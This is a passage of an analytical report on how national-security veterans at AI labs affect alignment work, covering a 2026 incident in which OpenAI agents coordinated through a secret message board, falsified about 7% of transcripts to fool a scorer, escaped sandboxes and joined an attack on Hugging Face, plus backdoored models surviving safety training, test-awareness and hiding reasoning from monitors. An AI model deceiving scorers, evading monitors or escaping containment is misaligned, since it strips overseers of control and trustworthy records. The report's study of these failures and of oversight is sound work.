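Misalignment is harder to measure, so this difference in detail does not show that alignment lost out. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into the more secure environments, and it reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment. The pause mainly delayed work on more capable models. On this evidence, the security response probably helped alignment researchers at OpenAI, at least in the short term.

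No outsider has publicly confirmed that. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and did not investigate OpenAI's planned changes.

### Compromised and misaligned models

Four months before the attack, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on misalignment for people who work in defense and intelligence. The paper distinguishes a model that an adversary has compromised from one that training has misaligned.

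A model is compromised if, for example, a foreign intelligence service slips material into its training data so that it gives bad advice whenever it sees a certain phrase. Someone planned that fault, and a good investigation might lead back to them. A misaligned model, by contrast, can go wrong without any enemy. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned to go right instead of to reach the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

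Making a misaligned model more capable can make it more dangerous. For example, a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things will hit more of them if it becomes more accurate.

A compromised model may behave just like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools can detect or limit both. Tests before release can also miss both. For example, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when they encountered a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior survived further training meant to remove it.

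CNAS recommends that national security agencies test their defenses on the assumption that the model is working against them. A team of testers would get access to whatever a misaligned model might have access to, such as email accounts or code, and look for ways to do harm without setting off the safeguards. A security officer would recognize this as a standard exercise in which the intruder is a model instead of a person.

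The paper is good evidence that security specialists can take misalignment seriously without treating it as another form of foreign attack. It recommends government funding for alignment research, because competition may lead the labs to invest too little in it. Anthropic trustee Richard Fontaine heads CNAS, but the paper gives only its three authors' views, not his or the institution's. The paper also received funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that supports a lot of AI safety work, so it may not be typical of the security world.

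### Models as untrustworthy insiders

AI systems now help write training data, design rewards and evaluate their successors. CNAS compares these roles to "trusted insider access" to a lab's development process. A misaligned model in such a role could pass its tendencies on to the next model. If the comparison is right, people who have spent their careers looking for disloyal employees should be useful to alignment researchers.

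#### Where the experience helps

OpenAI's worst organizational failure was that one team saw a warning sign in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know how much it mattered. Counterintelligence officers know this kind of failure well. Colleagues of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, noticed years before his arrest that he was living far beyond his salary. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Someone who has investigated a case like Ames's could help write those rules.

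Former officials could also help a lab tell other governments about a breach. Many would have known not to report an intrusion into a national health system to an inbox for public tip-offs. Phoning Australia's cybersecurity authorities might have saved days. But the choice of channel does not explain the 29 days that passed before OpenAI sent the email, and a commercial incident-response firm could also have advised the company to call.

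Distrusting good behavior until someone has verified it may be the most valuable habit. Models increasingly detect when researchers are testing them. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

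An insider-risk officer would not take an agent's word that it had left a monitor in place, and would want records the agent couldn't alter. Such records would have been useful in July. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents that wrote about tampering with their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but investigators still had to work with the altered records.

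#### Where the comparison breaks down

A human spy usually has a motive that predates the crime, such as debt, resentment or loyalty to another country, and investigators can look for it in bank records and foreign contacts. A model has no life outside the lab to investigate, and it can't be threatened with the loss of a salary or with prison. Any misaligned aims it has may come from the lab's own training.

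Catching a spy usually removes the problem, at least for a while, but stopping one AI agent leaves thousands of others running on the same weights and likely to respond in similar ways. Insider-risk programs are based on the assumption that most employees are loyal, but on Hugging Face's worst day nearly all the agents active on the message board joined the attack.

In other respects, a model is easier to investigate than a person. Researchers can read much of its reasoning, run copies of it through the same situation a thousand times, change one detail at a time, and then retrain it. Alignment researchers know how to do this, but few former intelligence officers do.

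Security instincts, such as punishing a model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to deceive, could even make the model worse. CNAS warns that training models to suppress such reasoning can teach them to hide it, which deprives monitors of their best evidence. Researchers also found that telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable didn't stop them from doing it but made them less likely to misbehave in other ways, apparently because they did not learn to think of themselves as breaking rules. An organization used to zero tolerance might reject that method without testing it.

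#### Containment as a substitute

The most serious objection to treating models as insiders is that containment doesn't change what a model is trying to do. In July, OpenAI's security team fixed the service that the agents had abused, but agents found another way out the day the service came back up because they were still trying to cheat.

Ordinary safeguards can greatly change a model's behavior without retraining it. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But that might not be enough in a large test. If 1,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction leaves 10, and in July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the new message board.

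Containment is tempting because it works quickly and is easier to test than alignment. A lab can check within weeks whether its sandboxes hold, then go back to training more capable models. Finding out whether it has changed a model's aims takes longer and may never produce a clear answer. If managers put off alignment research because containment had improved, security work would crowd it out even if nobody cut the alignment budget.

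There are hints of this in how OpenAI presents the incidents. In October, OpenAI cited them in a policy paper on helping cyber defenders, making misaligned models part of the case for stronger cybersecurity. However, the same paper also calls for better alignment. OpenAI has acknowledged that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August, it said it wanted stronger defenses and more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest training run. So far, OpenAI seems to be using containment to give alignment research more time rather than to replace it.

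The October cases make it harder to rely on containment for long. Agents already write and repair much of the software that labs run, including software that connects to the monitors. A lab could forbid agents to touch any of this software, but it would lose some of the speed that makes them valuable. Otherwise, it faces the alignment problem of building agents that leave the monitors alone even when nobody has told them to.

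#### The veterans' part in the response

OpenAI names no security veteran in its August account of the response. It names only one of the outside advisers that helped check its findings, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's speakers on the incident at the Black Hat security conference in August were Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

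Two of the former officials, Paul Nakasone, a member of the board's safety committee, and Aristedes Mahairas, the head of corporate security, could plausibly have advised on the response, but their posts don't show what either man did. The posts also don't make them responsible for the missed warning in May, because Nakasone helps oversee the company and Mahairas protects its offices and staff, and neither job involves running the systems in which it trains models.

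## Secrecy and outside scrutiny of alignment

Intelligence agencies assume that some of their people will eventually betray them, so they limit what each person knows. Under need-to-know access, employees see only the information their work requires, however senior or trusted they are. Compartmentalization extends this rule to whole projects by dividing secrets among separate groups, so that a spy in one group can't reveal what the others are doing.

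AI labs have adopted some of the same habits. Constantin reports that OpenAI puts its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and that Anthropic uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The threat of espionage gives both companies good reason to do this. But these measures could make alignment work less useful, even if its staff and budget stay the same.

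### What secrecy costs alignment research

Alignment researchers often need information held by other teams. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's staff failed to connect one team's warning signs with a later outage. Strict need-to-know rules would make similar failures more likely, because the people handling an outage might not be allowed to see another team's records, though nobody has blamed such rules for this failure.

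Researchers also need to talk to their counterparts at other companies. Labs monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, and a lab might gain an advantage by switching to a design whose reasoning people can't follow. Its rivals would then be tempted to do the same. To rule out such designs together, the labs have to tell each other something about what they are building.

Outside evaluators need even more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is still using the model internally. The danger also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning the model. The problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final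 version could not have caught them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated that attack, doubts that even a well-informed inspector is enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Accountants can certify a company's books because they agree on what the books should contain, but alignment researchers have no such agreement yet, and they can't reach one if they never see the evidence behind each other's conclusions.

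Staff may also keep quiet out of fear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. His worries about OpenAI's changing culture began before November 2023, and Katrina Mulligan and Paul Nakasone joined after that.

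Fear and compartmentalization make each other worse. Suppose ten people at a lab could notice that a model is hiding its intentions, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

| | Ten people can see the problem | Two people can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 30% chance of reporting it | 97% | 51% |
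| Each has a 15% chance of reporting it | 80% | 28% |

A lab that tightens access needs to work harder at making people feel safe to speak, because fewer people will see any given problem. As an invented example, if ten people see a problem, the lab will probably hear about it even if most of them are nervous, but it probably won't if only two people see it and both are nervous.

### The case for confidentiality

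The same arithmetic also supports the opposing argument. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is nearly 10% with ten people and about 2% with two.

Safety staff also hold some of a lab's most sensitive material. To find out whether a model would deceive its users, researchers may need its raw reasoning, its training records and early versions that still lack safeguards. A list of the tricks that got past a lab's monitors helps the lab decide what to fix, but it would also help someone who had stolen the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

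Sharing secrets with several outside evaluators gives spies more places to look for them, and evaluators can have security problems too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

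Leaks can also make executives share less with a lab's safety team, if they expect whatever they tell it to appear in the press. Some confidentiality therefore benefits alignment researchers themselves.

These are good arguments for controlling how information leaves a lab, but not for keeping evaluators out. A lab can have evaluators work on its machines, in its building, and agree with them beforehand on what they may publish. Its employees then need to know what they may tell those evaluators. In October 2026, at least one OpenAI researcher, by his own account, lost his job because of a dispute over that question.

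### The dismissals at OpenAI

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

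All three did alignment work. Korbak studied whether people can still monitor models by reading their reasoning, and was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, then returned to OpenAI and co-led its program on safety cases. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and worked on the same investigation as Korbak.

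OpenAI said the three safety researchers had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company added that its investigation had found they acted outside established procedures and broke the trust its work depends on.

The following week, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, on which Nakasone sits, and to two other groups responsible for safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

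Korbak's dispute is over what he told METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, by his account, OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still working out its rules, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

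Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The researchers say he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, understood that they supported it, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Wang says she was given access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Her account involves no outside organization, so if it is accurate and complete, the early reports that all three had passed information to an outside group were wrong about her. OpenAI's wording could still fit her account, because it covers "accessing" information as well as handling it.

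#### What the two sides dispute

On 9 October, after the letter appeared, OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The disagreement over whether the rules were clear may be easier to settle than the one over motives. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information but no clear rule on what employees may tell investigators it has invited in. If OpenAI published its instructions to Korbak, with their dates, outsiders could judge whether he broke a rule or OpenAI changed one afterward.

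The researchers also denied rumors that they were the source of an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. That supports the case for confidentiality, since by their account a leak about a safety problem had made it harder for safety researchers to solve. They said OpenAI never raised another allegation with them, about a memo shared at board level, so they had no chance to answer it.

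OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three supposedly mishandled or which organization received any of it. Its quoted statements also do not identify who ran the investigation or made the decision. The company may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees in detail, but without those facts outsiders cannot tell whether it punished serious breaches or ordinary safety work.

#### The researchers' recommendations

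The three ended their letter with recommendations to OpenAI:

1. Keep the promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and don't use the dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow that work.
2. Keep frontier models monitorable, and don't go ahead with developments that would make them harder to monitor while safety still depends on monitoring.
3. Publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organizations.

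The last recommendation is compatible with strict security. A counterintelligence officer would also want written rules, since an employee who doesn't know what can be shared may disclose a secret by accident. Researchers who are afraid of doing so may withhold findings that an evaluator needs.

#### Whether a security veteran was involved

No public source ties the decision to a security veteran, and neither the letter nor OpenAI's quoted statements mention one. The case is therefore evidence of how secrecy can affect alignment work, but not of who introduced it at OpenAI.

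Aristedes Mahairas, the former FBI agent who runs OpenAI's corporate security, could plausibly have been involved, because the company says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible policy violations. But his job doesn't show that he investigated these three people, and OpenAI was dismissing researchers over alleged leaks before he arrived. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team. This was also before Nakasone joined the board.

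The effect on alignment work is clearer than the cause. OpenAI lost three experienced researchers, including the person who knew most about how it had worked with METR on the technical side of the investigation. The researchers also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. That is harder to establish, and the researchers have an obvious stake in the dispute. Earlier in 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition on pacing AI development. If far fewer would sign a similar one now, that would suggest fear, though people could also have changed their minds.

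### Evaluators inside the labs

Over the same autumn, both companies let outsiders see more of their alignment work. OpenAI had supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including tests of GPT-5 for scheming and deception. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Under the newer arrangements, evaluators work inside the companies.

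| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, and how far AI is speeding up its research | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto reports |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
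| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but publishes some findings |

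#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. It gave six METR staff members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can't block what they publish, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is commercial, but it is also about safety for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly.

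METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it, which is what Cotra warned about. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic under this arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic would probably have removed that finding if it had controlled the conclusions as well as the evidence.

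#### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

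Transluce's access to OpenAI is narrower than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that the terms are not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get anything beyond what the agreement lists. Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control over its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

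The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits outside scrutiny. The agents that started the secret message board in May 2026 came from research models that OpenAI never planned to release. If Transluce found similar behavior in such a model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader assignment, covering training, testing and internal use. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal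 limits its conclusions.

Another rule is likely to discourage nervous employees from contacting Apollo's team. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wants to warn the team about a manager's decision therefore can't count on privacy. The team also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where it might learn about problems it had not thought to ask about.

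OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

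The three researchers feared that their dismissal would end OpenAI's work with METR, but it has not. OpenAI has partly met their request for clear rules, since its protocols for the assessors now cover discussions with employees. However, Apollo's terms restrict those discussions more than the researchers probably had in mind.

#### The veterans and outside access

Evaluators have gained more access to the labs since 2024, which counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out argument, that security veterans close the labs to scrutiny. Access might still have widened further without the veterans. The Hugging Face attack, competition between the two companies over their public promises, and a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators are enough to explain the increase, even if the veterans had no part in it.

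Some of OpenAI's terms resemble government rules for handling secrets. Assessors work in a secure on-site environment, and the company screens Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. A former intelligence official might well have suggested these terms to let evaluators see more, but so might a corporate lawyer, and OpenAI has not said who did.

Nakasone sits on the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings, including evidence that the public can't read, and can bring it disputes over access or redactions. Nakasone's experience should make him good at judging whether a redaction protects a real secret or only spares the company embarrassment. If the committee overruled an unjustified redaction, that would be a clear case of directors strengthening alignment work, though it would take a record of the discussion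 to show Nakasone's part in it.

### Whistleblower protection under California law

Employees who can't speak to an evaluator in private can still go to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting danger, or use contracts or policies to stop them from reporting it. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

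Such an employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees.

The list of protected recipients does not include evaluators such as METR, journalists, or researchers at other labs. The law would therefore not have clearly protected what Korbak and Balesni say they were doing. They describe their contacts with outsiders as part of their jobs, not as whistleblowing. An alignment researcher who wants an outside opinion on a puzzling test result is in a similar position.

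In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith through its listed channels. The company has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. In an undated comparison, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, found that Anthropic had also published a policy, which covers violations of its safety rules, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs.

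Compartmentalization can weaken even the protection that SB 53 does give. An employee who sees only one part of a project may notice something odd but not know enough to have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a catastrophic risk. The missing information may be held by a colleague whose work the employee isn't cleared to see.

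## Competition with China as a reason for speed

Secrecy can make alignment work less useful. Fear of losing to China could do more damage, by leaving too little time for the work. The main argument against the security veterans rests on that fear:

1. Careers in defense and intelligence train people to see rivalry between states.
2. Veterans bring that way of seeing into the labs.
3. To anyone who sees AI as a contest with China, delay looks dangerous.
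4. Alignment work needs delay, because researchers must study a model before the lab builds a stronger one.
5. So when a lab has to choose between them, alignment work loses.

The first premise fits some of the veterans well. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology competition with China at the White House. When Anthropic announced its advisory council in August 2025, two of its members, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, also sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In 2024, the commission had recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Their membership in 2025 does not prove that either man supported the recommendation.

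But some national security careers teach restraint. Jill Hruby, another council member, specializes in nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and arms control. Arms control means agreeing on limits with a rival one doesn't trust, which an international slowdown of AI would also require.

People who build the models support the fourth premise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, estimated that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

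Amodei also wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act on their own. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, any haste that the first veterans encouraged in 2024 hindered alignment researchers less than the same haste would now. But his company benefited from not slowing down in 2023, so he is not a neutral judge.

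### How rivalry becomes a question of survival

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, explains how this happens and supplies the second and third premises.

Deogin (2024) summarizes the theory in *Against Aschenbrenner*. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, usually a state. If the audience accepts the claim, it also accepts measures that it would normally reject. Deogin gives the example of a country that builds a coal plant whose smoke kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbor might seriously consider bombing the launch site, so the number of deaths can't explain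 the difference.

A former intelligence official at a lab might warn the chief executive that China will overtake the company within a year. Few researchers can match the official's authority, because listeners assume former officials know things they can't repeat. If the chief executive accepts the warning, cutting a month of alignment tests may look like a necessary sacrifice instead of a breach of the company's own rules.

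The audience matters as much as the speaker, because a veteran changes nothing if the chief executive already believed in the race. The theory also can't determine whether a threat is real. Hostile states do spy on AI companies, so a former official who says so is describing a real threat.

Deogin relies on Nathan Sears, who studied ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and AI. In these cases, some people described the danger as a threat to all of humanity, while others saw it as a threat to their own nation. Sears found that the great powers failed to deal with the danger when the second view prevailed. In the 1940s, for example, fear of losing an arms race defeated plans for international control of atomic energy. Governments did better with the ozone layer and, in part, with biological weapons.

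Ten cases can't show that talk of national survival caused the failures. The ozone hole was also an easier problem, since industry could replace the chemicals responsible, while nuclear arsenals had no available substitute. But Sears's distinction is still useful for judging the veterans. A veteran who tells a board that a misaligned model endangers everyone is also securitising AI, but in a way that favors delay.

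### Spending a lead on safety

A lead over China could instead give alignment researchers more time. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely because, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If American labs were a year ahead when AI began to improve itself rapidly, they could spend part of that year on alignment and still finish first. A lab tied with its Chinese rivals could not safely stop for a month. Washington could also use the lead to negotiate international safety rules.

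If Aschenbrenner is right, a veteran who helps the United States stay ahead is helping alignment work, even without ever mentioning it.

But racing for a lead also uses up time. Suppose a race makes dangerous systems arrive 12 months sooner, but gives the leading lab 6 more months that it can spend on alignment without being overtaken. The race helps alignment researchers only if each of those 6 months is worth more than two of the 12 they lost. That could be true, given what Amodei wrote about the weakness of early models, but supporters of the argument have to show it.

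#### Whether the lead is long enough

The American lead in AI may not last. Abiri (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, concludes that a country that drops its safety rules to move faster gives up something permanent for an advantage that disappears within months. However, a gap in test scores is only a rough measure of a lead, because it does not show how long the weaker side would need to close it.

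Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China (*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If a country had an 8-month lead and needed 5 years for alignment, it would still be 52 months short after using its whole lead. If Lifland is right, the lead alone won't give the United States enough time to make AI safe, and it will probably need an agreement with China.

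*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) measures the lead in computing power instead of months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, American labs can use that computing power to run more AI researchers and more experiments, so they could slow down and still have the stronger position.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split nine units equally, each would have 2.25 units to China's one, a much smaller lead than nine to one. The argument also depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. If the controls work, officials who campaign for them may be making a slowdown safer.

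#### Whether anyone would spend it

Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would want strong safety rules once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

Deogin objects more generally that once people believe their nation's survival depends on supremacy in AI, slowing down later goes against everything they have accepted. Deogin counted 31 mentions of national security in Aschenbrenner's essays and 6 of humanity. The count shows what Aschenbrenner emphasized, but not what a government or lab that agreed with him would do with a lead. Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 is better evidence of that, because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China and still asked for some of the lead to go to safety.

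#### Whether the race would stay peaceful

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could let a rival win, cause a war, or lead people to lose control of the AI. Aschenbrenner's plan can work only if China does not attack before the United States builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and accepts the American safety rules afterward.

Rendall and colleagues think that leaders would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over a danger that sounds like science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if a country could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to pause at that same point.

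They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public statements suggesting that China wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But China could start racing if it came to believe the story. This evidence comes from China's public behavior, so it can't rule out a secret program.

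#### Whether safety costs speed

Abiri also disputes the assumption that dropping safety rules makes a country faster. Companies have reported that well-designed rules make their work more efficient, because they know what regulators expect. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, and its findings may not apply well to AI.

If Abiri's point held for alignment, it would also undermine the veterans' critics, because a race would not threaten alignment work that didn't slow a lab down. Pachocki and Amodei both think that alignment work does slow labs down, and they know more than most outsiders about what it takes to align a frontier model.

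### Safety standards from the nuclear age

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute reject a premise that Aschenbrenner and many of his critics share, that AI calls for a new way of thinking about safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race and talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) both let AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and that the companies choose weaker standards than engineers already apply to other dangerous technology.

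Their role model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr developed ways to measure risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life, and that designers should aim far lower. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and let society decide how much to accept.

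If engineers could set firm limits during the Cold War, rivalry with China is a poor excuse for abandoning them. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using terms such as "safety case" without the strict requirements those terms carry in engineering.

This is a good objection to using unreliable models in weapons or power stations, which already have safety standards. Starr's method is harder to apply to loss of control, because nobody has a record of past accidents from which to calculate the probability, and a model that recognizes a test can hide the behavior engineers want to count.

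Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is also weaker where it treats arms-race talk and existential-risk talk as equally harmful. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control. The arms-race argument pushes people toward accepting that risk, but someone who worries about human survival can use Starr's limit of 1 in 10,000 to reject it. If losing control killed everyone, a 10% risk in one year would be 1,000 times that limit.

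Inside a lab, the argument that AI is dangerous can also be used to justify building it quickly. The lab's leaders might warn that AI could destroy humanity, then conclude that their own company must build it first because it is more careful than the others. They could reach both views without any influence from national security veterans.

### What the labs and their veterans have said

Anthropic set up its advisory council to help the United States and its close democratic allies maintain "enduring technological advantages" in an era of strategic competition. The council's tasks were to find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, strengthen partnerships with government, and support standards for responsible national security applications. None of these tasks concerned alignment research or the pace of development.

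The mandate reads much as the critics would expect. But Anthropic wrote it when it created the council, so the members did not bring this aim with them, although Chhabra already worked at Anthropic and could have helped write it. The aim doesn't necessarily require faster development either, because a country can also keep an advantage by denying its rivals chips.

At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, Chhabra divided the competition with China into three races: building the most advanced models, spreading American AI around the world, and adopting it in government. He warned that winning the first two would achieve little without the third. On chips, talent and energy, he said, "we ought to be maxing out everything we can do", according to the forum's transcript.

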